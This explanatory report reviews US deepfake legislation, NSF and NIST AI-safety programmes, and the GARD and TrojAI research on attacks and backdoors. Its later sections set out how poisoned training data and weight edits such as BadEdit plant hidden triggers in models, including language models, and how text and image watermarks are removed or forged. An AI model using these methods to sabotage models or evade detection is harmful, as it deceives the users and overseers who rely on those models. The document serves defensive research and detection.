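The President signed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020 on 20 December 2019. A client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019), highlights two provisions, one on reporting and one on a prize.

The reporting provision is now in the U.S. Code under the title *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications*. It gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to report to the congressional intelligence committees. The director had to assess how well China and Russia could make and detect deepfakes, and how quickly and confidently US agencies could recognise them. The director also had to explain how those agencies would cope as deepfakes became more numerous and more convincing, and what research they had planned, including at IARPA. The director must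 also notify the committees whenever there is credible evidence that a foreign government has aimed deepfakes at US elections.

Congress required yearly updates to the report but repealed that requirement in December 2022, a few months after image generators such as Stable Diffusion became freely available.

The other provision created a prize for software that detects manipulated media automatically. It allowed IARPA $5 million, according to Federal News Network, compared with the roughly $88 million DARPA put into MediFor. In the House, Jennifer Wexton wanted NSF to run competitions too, and introduced the *Deep Fake Detection Prize Competition Act* (2019) the day before the President signed the defence act. The NSF law Congress passed a year later contained no such prize.

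The *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (IOGAN Act) of 23 December 2020 requires NSF to support competitively awarded research on manipulated and synthetic media, and NIST to support research on the measurements and standards that tool developers need. It also gave the heads of both agencies a year to send Congress a joint report on whether they could work with private companies on detection.

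The Act places only a loose research duty on NSF. The agency "shall support" research that "may include" forensic tools, watermarks, studies of public understanding and joint work with DARPA and IARPA, so a single grant on any of these would arguably satisfy the law. Congress defined the technology more carefully. The Act's title names GANs, but its text also covers comparable techniques developed later, including the diffusion models behind many of the leading generators by 2024. These models start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture.

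On 1 January 2021, the defence act for fiscal 2021 became law over the President's veto. It required the Department of Homeland Security to report on "digital content forgeries" every year for five years, according to a contributor to The Hill. It also required the Defense Department to study the risk that adversaries would make deepfakes of service members or their families, according to *U.S. Laws Address Deepfakes* by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

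The same defence act contained the National AI Initiative Act, which gave NIST its main duties on AI. It gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, with common definitions of properties such as interpretability and robustness, and one year to produce guidance on sharing data and documenting datasets. It also allowed NIST to support research on how AI systems withstand unexpected inputs and attacks. Congress authorised $64 million for this work in fiscal 2021, rising by about 10 per cent a year to $93.7 million in 2025.

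The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) directed NSF to fund AI research and create a network of research institutes, each with an initial five-year award. An institute could focus on one sector, such as health, or on a general problem, such as trustworthiness. NSF had to create the network only if Congress appropriated money for it.

In August 2022 Congress added to NIST's duties through the CHIPS and Science Act. The Act allowed NIST to set up testbeds for studying failures of AI systems and attacks on them. Congress also told NIST to keep supporting AI research, partly by expanding its scientific staff and facilities, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Artificial intelligence*. PolicyRisk's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the same section, lists work on standards for explainable, robust and safe AI.

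| Law | Agency | Duty and deadline | Money in the provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence act, fiscal 2020 | Director of National Intelligence | Report on foreign deepfakes within 180 days | None |
| Defence act, fiscal 2020 | IARPA | Prize for detection software | $5 million authorised |
| IOGAN Act, December 2020 | NSF | Support research on synthetic media; no deadline | None |
| IOGAN Act, December 2020 | NIST | Support research on measurements and standards; no deadline | None |
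| IOGAN Act, December 2020 | NSF and NIST | Joint report within a year | None |
| National AI Initiative Act, January 2021 | NIST | Risk framework within two years; data guidance within one | $64.0 million for 2021, rising to $93.7 million for 2025, authorised |
| National AI Initiative Act, January 2021 | NSF | Network of research institutes; no deadline | Depends on appropriations |
| CHIPS and Science Act, August 2022 | NIST | Optional testbeds; no deadline | Left the 2021 sums unchanged |

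As the table shows, Congress authorised a budget for NIST's duties on robustness and interpretability, but assigned its duties on synthetic media in a separate law that did not authorise one.

Some of this work is publicly visible. NIST published the first version of its risk framework in January 2023, within weeks of the deadline, and NSF funded institutes. The reports on deepfakes are harder to trace because Congress had the intelligence director's report and the joint NSF and NIST report sent to its committees but did not require their publication.

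### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF's clearest move into AI safety was a grant programme that none of these laws had named. In February 2023 it published the call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), with the private partners Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. A learning-enabled system, such as a self-driving car or a program that reads medical scans, has a part that learned its behaviour from data.

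NSF planned to spend $20 million, half in each of two rounds. A smaller project could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and a larger one up to $1.5 million over four. NSF expected to fund at most five smaller and four larger projects in each round, which would total $10 million if each received the maximum. Only US universities and non-profit organisations could apply.

The programme covered both robustness and interpretability. For robustness, NSF wanted systems that stay safe in rare or unfamiliar conditions, but it excluded research on defending them against attackers. A project on cars that misread stop signs in heavy snow would qualify, but not one on signs altered by vandals. For interpretability, NSF invited research on methods for reverse-engineering a model's internal logic to find behaviour that ordinary testing would miss.

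Every proposal needed four labelled parts, and NSF would return any proposal without them unread. For a delivery robot, a team could have filled them in this way:

- **Components:** the parts that learn, such as the network that recognises people in the camera image, and why they suit the robot.
- **Rationale:** the safety claim in plain language, such as "the robot will not touch a person", and why it matters.
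- **Safety plan:** the conditions under which the claim holds, such as indoor light and a top speed of one metre per second, and a method for measuring how far the robot meets it.
- **Validation:** simulations and prototypes to check the method. The larger projects also had to experiment on a real system.

NSF asked for precise claims with error bounds because a clean test record can mislead. If a robot completes 1,000 independent test runs without touching anyone, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a fleet making 10,000 deliveries a day would have about 30 accidents a day. This calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real deliveries, which is why each team had to state its conditions.

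In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, or about $1 million each. Two of them took quite different approaches to the same problem.

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison planned algorithms that recognise when an input is unlike the training data. A model trained only to tell cats from dogs has no "fox" answer, so it may label a picture of a fox "dog" with great confidence. A second check that measures how unusual the picture is could withhold that answer and pass the picture to a person. Choosing the cut-off is hard because a strict one would also reject ordinary dogs in odd poses, and people who receive too many false alarms stop paying attention to them.

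A University of Virginia project called CRASH tests existing software for self-driving cars by searching for traffic situations in which it fails. The researchers planned to create these situations with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and then improve the software so that it does not fail the same way again. The situations have to be rare but realistic, because an unrestricted search would find useless cases, such as a pedestrian who appears from nowhere a metre in front of the car. The project uses an adversary only as a testing tool, so the work stayed within NSF's rules.

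Both projects reduce risk without removing it. The Wisconsin method can fail on an unfamiliar input that resembles familiar ones, and the Virginia search can miss a dangerous situation. NSF acknowledged in its call that proving safety for every possible input may be impossible.

### Does a private donor set the agenda?

Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total. Critics of such arrangements worry that a donor can steer a whole public programme by paying for a small part of it, which here would have meant influencing $15 million of public money.

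NSF limited the donors' role by running the peer review and making the award decisions itself. Employees of the two foundations could not take part in a proposal, even unpaid or by writing a letter of support. The foundations could observe the review and read unattributed reviews and panel summaries, and NSF would share the projects' yearly and final reports with them.

These rules limit a donor's influence over the choice between proposals, but a donor has more influence earlier, when the partners decide what the call will cover. An online forum post, *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, says the announcement followed "a year of negotiation". The wording of the call reflects the interests of people who worry about advanced AI. One of its examples of a silent failure is a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", a concern much more common among those people than in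 ordinary software engineering.

The first awards suggest that the influence weakened after that. Most of the 11 projects were about robots, vehicles, power grids or reinforcement learning, areas where American engineering departments already had strong groups. Only two, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and the University of Illinois, were about systems that generate text or other content. None of NSF's summaries mentions looking inside a model to interpret it, although the call had invited such work. A donor who wanted a specific research programme would have done better to fund it directly.

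The programme was also so small that it could hardly have distorted NSF's priorities. Its $10 million a year was little more than 1 per cent of the $825 million the agency spent on AI research in fiscal 2024. Such distortion would be a more serious concern in a narrow field where one co-funded programme supplied most of the public money. Publishing the negotiated drafts of a call for proposals would let outsiders see what each partner had asked for.

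### TRAILS

NSF also funds research on these problems through its institutes. The University of Maryland leads the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), which opened on 4 May 2023. University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023) announced a $20 million award. According to TRAILS, NSF and NIST shared the cost, and the other members are George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University. Over the five-year term that Congress set for such institutes, the award averages about $4 million a year across the four universities.

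TRAILS combines computer science with law, education and social science. Its researchers study what trust in AI consists of, whether technical methods make AI trustworthy, and which policies sustain trust. They also aim to include the people AI affects in designing it, including communities that developers have usually ignored, according to TRAILS's *NIST Partners with NSF on New Institute for Trustworthy AI*.

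This continues XAI's unfinished work on measuring whether people's trust in a system matches its reliability, which takes both social scientists and engineers.

The institute passes on some of its money as small grants. In one round it gave a total of $750,000 to seven teams, according to Maryland Today's *$750K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-Led Coalition on Trustworthy AI*. Grants of this size, about $107,000 on average, can pay for a first study and help a team apply for more money, but they cannot support evaluations on the scale of those DARPA funded.

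### NIST names the attacks and builds a testbed

NIST's first contribution to robustness was a common vocabulary. Researchers had used attack names inconsistently, which made their results hard to compare. In January 2024 NIST published a taxonomy that classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows and can change, and when the attack takes place.

An evasion attack alters the input to a finished model, as with the stickers on the stop sign. A poisoning attack tampers with the training data, so the model learns incorrect behaviour before anyone uses it. A privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model, such as whether a particular patient's record was in a hospital's dataset. A defence against one type may do nothing against another. For example, filtering camera images for suspicious patterns cannot repair a model that learned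 from poisoned data.

In July 2024 NIST released Dioptra, free software for testing models against such attacks. A user loads a model and a dataset, chooses an attack and a defence, and records how the model performs with each combination. For example, a model might label 95 of 100 pictures correctly, 40 after an attack, and 70 after the same attack with a defence in place, so the defence recovers 30 of the 55 lost answers. Testing the defence on untouched pictures is also important, because if it cuts the original 95 to 80, a buyer who rarely faces attacks may be better off without it.

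Dioptra is the kind of testbed Congress had in mind in the CHIPS and Science Act, and it resembles the one DARPA funded in GARD. Neither can certify a model as safe, because a good score covers only the attacks the user tried. An attacker who knows the defence can design a new attack to get past it.

### NIST's report on synthetic content

NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4) reviews existing studies on forged media. It compares hiding a mark in the content, attaching a record of its origin, and looking for traces that a generator left behind. NIST ran no new tests of detectors. The agency posted a draft for comment in April 2024 and published the final version that November, when several governments and foundations pledged money for research on the same subject.

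A simple hidden watermark changes the last binary digit of the brightness values of chosen pixels. A brightness of 150 might become 151, a change that software can read but nobody can see. Anyone who knows which pixels carry the mark can erase it by overwriting those digits, and ordinary compression may also erase it. Newer methods spread the mark throughout the picture, so a single crop or filter usually leaves enough of it to detect.

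One method for text uses the way language models write, a word or part of a word at a time. Before each word, the software uses the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and nudges the model towards green. Readers notice nothing, but a detector that can rebuild the lists counts the green words. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, ordinary human writing should contain about half green words. For *g* green words out of *n*, the distance from that expectation is:

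*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) ÷ (√*n*/2)

If 140 of 200 words are green, *z* is 5.7, and the chance that a human writer would reach that count by luck is less than one in ten million. In a 50-word text with the same 70 per cent share, *z* is only 2.8, and about one human text in 300 would score as high. An office that checked thousands of short messages would wrongly accuse many writers.

An attacker can remove this watermark by having another model rephrase the text, because the second model does not use the lists. In one set of results that NIST cited, repeated rephrasing cut the detection rate to 20 per cent for texts of about 225 words. Another study found only a slight loss of detection in practical settings for texts longer than about 400 words. The watermark also works poorly where there is little choice of words, as in the answer to "1 + 1 =".

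Researchers have proved that an attacker can remove any image watermark that changes the pixels only slightly. The attacker adds random noise to destroy the mark, then uses an AI model to clean up the picture. The proof does not cover marks that shape the picture from the start of generation, but researchers have removed some of those too, with enough access to the detector or enough marked images.

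Attackers can also forge watermarks. Researchers worked out the rules of some text watermarks and produced text that detectors attributed to the wrong model 80 per cent of the time. An attacker could instead make a small but harmful change to a marked text, such as inserting an insult, and the mark would still point to the original model's developer.

Even a watermark that nobody could remove or forge would have limits. Most watermarks come from separate software that runs alongside the model, so anyone with the source code can switch it off. If each company keeps its detector private, a newspaper may have to consult a different service for every generator. A public detector solves that problem but lets attackers test versions of a fake until one passes.

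**Provenance records.** A second approach is to attach a record of when, where and with what tool someone made the file. The best-known system comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The camera or editing program computes a short code from the picture and its record, then signs the code with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the picture or the record has changed since.

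The signature does not prove that the record is true. If someone photographs a deepfake on a good screen, the camera will produce a valid signature for a photograph of an event that never happened. Thieves may also extract the secret key from a camera and use it to sign anything.

Provenance records are often lost in everyday use because many social media platforms strip such data from uploaded files, partly to protect users' privacy. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of forgery, especially for pictures from freelancers and eyewitnesses, who are less likely to own the right equipment. NIST also cited an experiment in which people trusted honest media less when it carried a notice that its provenance record was incomplete than when it had no record. A partly adopted system could therefore damage trust in real news.

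**Detectors.** The third approach needs no cooperation from the person who made the file, which makes it the only one that can catch a determined forger who avoids both marks and records. NIST's summary of published results shows how unreliable it was:

| Material | Published results in NIST's review |
|---|---|
| Images from a generator absent from training | Accuracy of 61% to 70% in one study; 50% to 62% in another, with AUC from 0.52 to 0.91 |
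| Video | Accuracy of 62% to 99% and AUC of 0.82 to 0.98 in a 2023 survey |
| Audio | Accuracy from 50% to well above 90%, depending on the method and data |
| Short text | Little better than chance in several studies |
| Text of about 750 words | AUC of about 0.90; for the best detectors, about 0.80 or more after rephrasing |

In one image study, the AUC reached 0.91 but accuracy never rose above 62 per cent. A badly placed threshold could explain the gap. Suppose a detector labels anything scoring above 0.5 as fake. It gives two real pictures scores of 0.1 and 0.2, and two fakes from a new generator scores of 0.3 and 0.4. Every fake scores above every real picture, so the AUC is a perfect 1.0, but the detector labels all four as real, so its accuracy is 50 per cent. A lower threshold would fix this, but an office needs examples from the new generator to find the right one.

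Text detectors also flagged English text as machine-written more often when the writer was not a native speaker, which makes them a poor basis for accusing a student of cheating. People were also unreliable at spotting machine-made content. In one 2023 study, experienced chatbot users classified answers correctly between 61 and 100 per cent of the time, but other studies, including one on images and sound, found accuracy close to chance.

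These figures describe generators from 2024 and earlier, so they are probably an optimistic guide to how an old detector performs on newer fakes.

NIST concluded that no single technique was enough and that most needed more testing. It recommended layers of protection for high-risk uses such as elections and defence. For example, a hidden watermark might survive when a platform strips a file's provenance record, and a detector might catch a file that has neither. NIST also thought most of the approaches might be years away from wide use on phones.

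Labelling helps least with sexual images of real people made without their consent. A label saying the picture is fake does not undo the humiliation, and offenders often use freely available models whose safeguards they can remove. NIST also found that the law hindered research, because a company testing whether its model could produce images of child abuse might create illegal material and had no immunity from prosecution.

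### Do mandates without money change anything?

Sceptics of laws like the IOGAN Act argue that an agency given a new duty but no new money will relabel existing work. NIST's record on forensics partly supports them. NIST had opened its media forensics tests to outsiders four months before the Act, and in 2024 it was still using videos from 2018. The Act set no minimum amount for NSF to spend, so it could not protect any particular grant when NSF began ending awards in 2025.

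NIST's report on synthetic content is also weak evidence that the Act had an effect. It came almost four years after the Act, and NIST linked it to a presidential order of October 2023, which supplied the definition of synthetic content. The order set a short deadline and seems to have had more effect than the Act, which did not set one.

Authorisation does not guarantee funding either. Congress authorised $85.2 million for NIST's AI duties in fiscal 2024 and $93.7 million in 2025. According to National Science and Technology Council figures, NIST's AI research came to about three-fifths of the authorised amount in both years, though the 2025 figure is an estimate. The comparison is rough because the council's figures may not cover the same activities as the law.

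Defenders of mandates answer that a law gives an agency a claim to future money. In 2019, for example, a House committee proposed at least $8 million more for NIST's quantum programme and cited the new law authorising it, according to Breaking Defense's *HAC Pumps Up NIST Research on Emerging Tech* (2019). The same committee proposed a $4 million increase for AI standards, before the National AI Initiative Act existed. The committee could evidently add money without an authorisation, but having one gave supporters a figure to argue from.

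The defenders also have a good case where the work is cheap. A framework, a taxonomy or a review of existing studies takes mainly staff time and consultation, and NIST produced all three. New test data costs more because an agency has to pay people to make it, as DARPA did for MediFor. A law that orders measurement research without funding such data will probably produce guidance on how to test detectors but very few tests.

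## Research on attacks and hidden backdoors, 2019 to 2026

NIST's taxonomy gave researchers names for attacks on AI models, and its Dioptra software let them try those attacks. DARPA and IARPA funded research on defences. DARPA's GARD programme, which ran from 2019 to 2024, funded work on defences that would stop more than one kind of attack. IARPA's TrojAI programme, announced in February 2019, funded work on detecting whether someone had sabotaged a model before the buyer received it. NIST tested TrojAI's detectors on thousands of models and published the scores, so there is an unusually full record of what worked.

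### GARD and the attacker who adapts

By 2019 researchers had published many defences against altered images, and other researchers kept breaking them. The trouble starts with the way an attacker alters a picture. The attacker calculates how much the model's error *L* would grow if each pixel of the picture *x* changed slightly, then moves every pixel a small step *ε* in the harmful direction:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∂*L*/∂*x*)

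Suppose a defender adds a step that rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A tiny change in a pixel now usually makes no difference to the result, so when an attacker calculates how each pixel affects the result, the answer is zero and the attack fails. The model itself is as fragile as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out of the calculation, and the altered picture will often fool the whole system.

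In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defences and found that seven relied on hiding the slope. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Florian Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The inventors of those 13 had tried to test them against adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence, but their tests were too weak.

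DARPA divided GARD into theory, defences and evaluation. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) reported that the agency blamed slow progress on the lack of a general theory of why machine learning is vulnerable and suggested that applicants draw ideas from immune systems and game theory.

The attraction of theory is that a proof can cover every attack of a given size, including attacks nobody has invented. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published an example in 2019, the year of DARPA's call. Their method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the winning answer gets a share *p* of the votes, no change to the picture smaller than *R* can alter the result:

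*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is 0.64. On the same scale, turning one pixel of a colour picture from black to white changes the picture by 1.73. The guarantee therefore covers a faint change spread over the whole picture, but not a sticker on a stop sign.

GARD needed better tests for attacks that proofs could not cover. According to DARPA's overview of the programme, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, the usual tests relied on simple measures that might have little to do with security. The programme's testbed, Armory, tests a defence in a scenario that specifies the task, the data, and what the attacker can know and change. Attacks could come through images, video, audio or other sensors, or through the training data. Armory takes its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness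 Toolbox, a software library started by IBM that provides ready-made attacks and defences in a common format. Researchers can also adapt an attack to a particular defence and run it again.

The programme also released a dataset and training materials (Cooper, 2024, *DARPA Initiative Open Sources Tools Repository for AI Adversarial Defenses Evaluation*). The dataset, APRICOT, contains more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places, where light and viewing angle can make an attack fail even if it works on a screen. The training materials include "test dummies", simple defences with known flaws that researchers can practise on. Bruce Draper, GARD's manager, told MeriTalk that cryptography had improved because its researchers let outsiders try to break their work.

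Armory has the same limit as Dioptra. A good score covers only the attacks that somebody has tried, so it is most convincing after skilled attackers have tried to lower it.

GARD's main public legacy is these tools, several of which gained users after the programme ended. It left no series of scores like TrojAI's. Its full cost was roughly $40 million, assuming that each of its four years cost the $10 million DARPA requested for fiscal 2024. The actual total could differ considerably, since MediFor's yearly budget varied more than fivefold.

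### How a backdoor gets into a model

A Trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. IARPA worried about backdoors because agencies often use models from vendors or public repositories and cannot see how they were trained. Its TrojAI programme therefore concentrated on inspecting finished models, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

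Attackers usually plant a Trojan by poisoning the training data. For a model that recognises road signs, an attacker might take some pictures of stop signs, paste a small red polygon on each sign and change the label to "speed limit". The attacker then trains the model on these pictures together with thousands of normal ones. The model learns to read ordinary signs correctly, so a buyer who tests it on ordinary pictures sees nothing wrong, but it also learns to classify a stop sign with a red polygon as a speed limit sign.

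The evaluators made their Trojans more selective by also putting the polygon on other signs and keeping those labels correct, so the model could not just learn to react to any red polygon. Some triggers worked only in one part of the picture or in one colour, and others were a colour filter over the whole image.

The same approach worked on very different systems. One trigger made an object detector miss a single zebra in a herd while finding the others. In a simple computer game, the evaluators rewarded an agent for walking into lava whenever the trigger was present. For software that detects malicious PDF files, they added the trigger to harmless files without changing their labels. The model learned to associate the trigger with harmless files, so an attacker could get a malicious file past the check by adding the trigger to it.

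An attacker with access to a finished language model can plant a backdoor without retraining it. Reese and colleagues described a method called BadEdit, which directly changes selected numbers inside the model. With 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, its inventors often reached attack success rates near 100 per cent, with almost no loss of ordinary performance.

### Four years of sealed tests

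The evaluators trained 19,264 models for the tests, about half of them with Trojans. The rounds began with image classifiers in June 2020. Later rounds covered text, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and, in 2024, language models with up to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns).

For most rounds, NIST published a training set of models with the answers, used a hidden test set for the leaderboard, and kept a second hidden set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set. The first round had 1,000 training models and 100 models in each hidden set.

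Each team packaged its detector as a single file and shared it with NIST. NIST's system copied the file to a virtual machine without a network connection, ran it on the hidden test models and posted the score on a public website. Teams could submit about every 12 hours. They never received the test models, because researchers could have examined each one by hand, and IARPA wanted tools that worked without an expert. Outsiders could also enter, though fewer did than the organisers had hoped.

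NIST at first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. If a detector gives a clean model a probability *p* of containing a Trojan, the penalty is −ln(1 − *p*), which is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, 2.3 when it is 0.9 and 6.9 when it is 0.999. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers and spent much of their time adjusting probabilities instead of finding Trojans, so NIST switched to AUC.

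The change made sense for research, but a buyer with one suspicious model needs the probability that it has a backdoor, which a ranking of many models does not provide. In a 2024 round on models that recognise traffic from hijacked computers, one detector had an AUC of 0.72, but its average penalty of 0.97 was higher than it would have received for giving a probability of 50% every time.

NIST also had to stop detectors from scoring well for the wrong reason. A badly trained model can make mistakes that look like a Trojan, and a clean model may be vulnerable to the attacks that GARD studied. The evaluators therefore made their models as accurate as they could and trained them to resist altered images. In later rounds they provided fewer training models (12 in the first language-model round) to favour detectors that did not need hundreds of examples.

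### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for traces of a Trojan in a model's parameters, or weights, without running the model. The simplest version uses only the last layer of a classifier, which has a row of weights for each possible answer. If a trigger can make the model classify any picture as a "speed limit", the model has to give that answer for a much wider range of inputs than the others, and the row for that answer tends to have extra positive weight. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) demonstrated the effect on TrojAI's image models, for both polygon and colour-filter triggers.

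To use this clue, a detector adds up each row and checks whether one total stands apart:

*Q* = (largest − second largest) ÷ (largest − smallest)

If five rows have totals of 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.4 and 5.4, *Q* is the gap between the two largest totals divided by the range, 3.0 ÷ 3.6, or 0.83. If the last total were 2.5, *Q* would be 0.14. The cut-off can be chosen using models known to be clean or sabotaged.

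Most teams used many more features. A team from the International Computer Science Institute in California calculated the minimum, maximum, average and spread of the weights in each layer, along with measures of their structure. It then trained an ordinary classifier on these figures, using models that NIST had labelled clean or Trojaned. The method needs no sample inputs, and in five of the seven rounds for which Reese and colleagues give times, it checked all the models in under 17 minutes.

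Comparing weights is harder when models started from different random numbers. Two networks can behave identically while their internal units are in a different order, so the same position in each holds unrelated weights. To address this, one team sorted the weights by size before comparing them. This raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small networks for reading handwritten digits, which came from a separate competition, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 on one group of TrojAI image models. Developers had adapted models like these from a common original, so the positions of the weights carried information that sorting removed.

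Trojans are also harder to detect in a large network with a simple task, because the network has many spare weights and an attacker can spread the Trojan over them in changes too small to stand out. Even a correct alarm doesn't reveal the trigger, so the buyer gets only a probability that the network contains a Trojan, with no evidence to show the vendor.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, a basic search has four steps:

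1. Choose an answer that the attacker might have wanted, such as "speed limit".
2. Put a faint random patch on clean pictures of other signs.
3. Adjust the patch repeatedly so that more of the pictures come out as "speed limit", while keeping it small.
4. Repeat the search for every other answer, and flag the model if one answer needs an unusually small patch.

In mathematical terms, the software looks for a mask *m*, which sets where the patch goes, and a pattern *d*, which sets its colours. For pictures *x*, model *f* and suspected answer *t*, it minimises:

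Σ *L*(*f*((1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*d*), *t*) + *λ*·|*m*|

The first part falls as more pictures produce the suspected answer, and the second part penalises a large patch. *λ* sets the balance between them.

The number of searches grows quickly with the number of possible answers. A Purdue University team worked on one answer at a time, favouring those whose patch was already shrinking fast. This cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with well-known methods that search every answer. In an object-detection round, existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, but NIST allowed 10 minutes. The Purdue group's ODSCAN searched only the most likely pairs of objects and finished in a few hundred seconds.

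Text needs a different search because a word can't be changed by a small amount. Purdue's PICCOLO represented the unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusted them gradually until a few suspicious words stood out. It then checked whether the model was unusually sensitive to any of them.

For language models, the Purdue group switched from searching for the trigger to searching for the planted response. If an attacker has trained a model to answer with a fixed sentence, the model is very likely to complete that sentence once given its first word, even without the trigger. The group's program, BAIT, tries each word in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to a set of ordinary prompts. If the model repeatedly continues with the same sentence, BAIT flags the model. The evaluators had seen a similar weakness in their own models, one of which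 would complete "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger.

BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 in its developers' experiments, compared with 0.61 for the methods they adapted for comparison, and scored 1.00 in TrojAI's first language-model round. That round had only 12 test models, and its Trojans used fixed sentences, which suit BAIT. The evaluators later planted less fixed behaviour. For example, one model answered the question correctly and then drifted into an advertisement for an invented product, worded differently each time.

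The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in five of the rounds.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Malicious Android apps, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Traffic from hijacked computers, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

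The two object-detection rounds suggest that weight analysis works better when the models are similar. In August 2022 the models came from two designs and one dataset, so a detector could learn what normal weights looked like. In February 2023 the designs and datasets were more varied, and weight analysis fell well behind. Reese and colleagues judged trigger inversion arguably the more successful approach overall, especially for larger models, but it takes far more computing. A buyer with thousands of models could use weight analysis to choose which ones to test with trigger inversion.

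### Clean models that look sabotaged

Some models develop a trigger without an attacker planting one. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, the model may learn to identify cows by the grass, and someone could exploit that shortcut. Reese and colleagues called such weaknesses "natural" Trojans. They matter to buyers because a detector that finds one will flag it as sabotage even when the vendor is honest.

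The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. In most of the first 12 rounds, such models made up between 4 and 14 per cent of the clean models. In several rounds, the misjudged models tended to have had stronger training against altered images. This training, a standard defence against one kind of attack, may therefore make a clean model look sabotaged, but the link did not appear in every round and the laboratory did not establish that the training caused the errors.

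The laboratory also searched for small patches that would fool image classifiers from the September 2022 round. Some worked on clean models, but less reliably than the planted triggers, which nearly always worked. Except where the search had rediscovered a planted trigger, no patch with the size and position that the evaluators used for their polygons succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time.

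Purdue's Ex-Ray tries to separate the two by examining which of a model's internal features a suspicious patch changes. Suppose a patch makes a model mistake cats for dogs. If it changes the features that normally distinguish dogs from cats, the patch probably contains crude dog features, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. If it changes features unrelated to either animal, an attacker is a more likely explanation. Adding this check raised the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41 per cent.

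### Weak backdoors

A detector can use reliability to tell planted triggers from natural ones only if attackers plant strong triggers, and weak ones may be enough for them. A trigger that works 20 per cent of the time has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of working at least once in ten tries. A weak backdoor also needs fewer poisoned examples.

Most of the programme's detectors were trained on strong backdoors. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tested the detectors on weaker ones, using models that the evaluators had trained but left out of the official rounds. They reran every team's submissions to a 2023 question-answering round, and the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05, even though most of the new backdoors were far weaker than the originals.

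The first language-model round gave a much worse result. Four teams' detectors had a perfect AUC on the official test, but their scores on weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. The researchers had only 12 models with weaker backdoors, so a few errors could change a score considerably. "Weaker" also covered any success rate up to 95 per cent, which includes backdoors that would satisfy most attackers. The sample is too small to estimate how often such detectors fail, but it shows that a detector can score perfectly on one kind of backdoor and still fail on a slightly different one.

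### Looking for the Trojan inside a language model

The same institute studied what happens inside a language model when a trigger appears. It took 40 models, some with several Trojans, and gave them prompts with and without the triggers. After each layer of the model, it recorded the internal state at the end of the prompt as a list of numbers, *h*. It then built a linear probe, one of the simplest possible detectors, from the difference between two averages:

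*w* = average *h* when the Trojan is active − average *h* otherwise

score = *w* · *h*

A high score means a new prompt resembles the ones that set off the Trojan. The researchers repeated the experiment with the trigger's last word in the harmless prompts, so that the probe could not tell the two kinds of prompt apart by that word alone.

Using the best layer for each Trojan, the probes had a mean AUC of 0.935. The mean was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to give the planted response directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response had appeared at a random later point in the training examples. The probes usually reached full performance by about the fourth of 32 layers, so an active Trojan can be detected early in the model's computation.

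These scores come from an easier task than the one in NIST's rounds, because the probe detects prompts that contain a trigger rather than models that contain a Trojan. The researchers also needed examples with the trigger to build the probe, and a buyer who had those would already know about the sabotage. Choosing the best layer by its test score inflates the average slightly. Still, if someone found a way to build a probe without knowing the trigger, it could monitor a model already in use with little compute.

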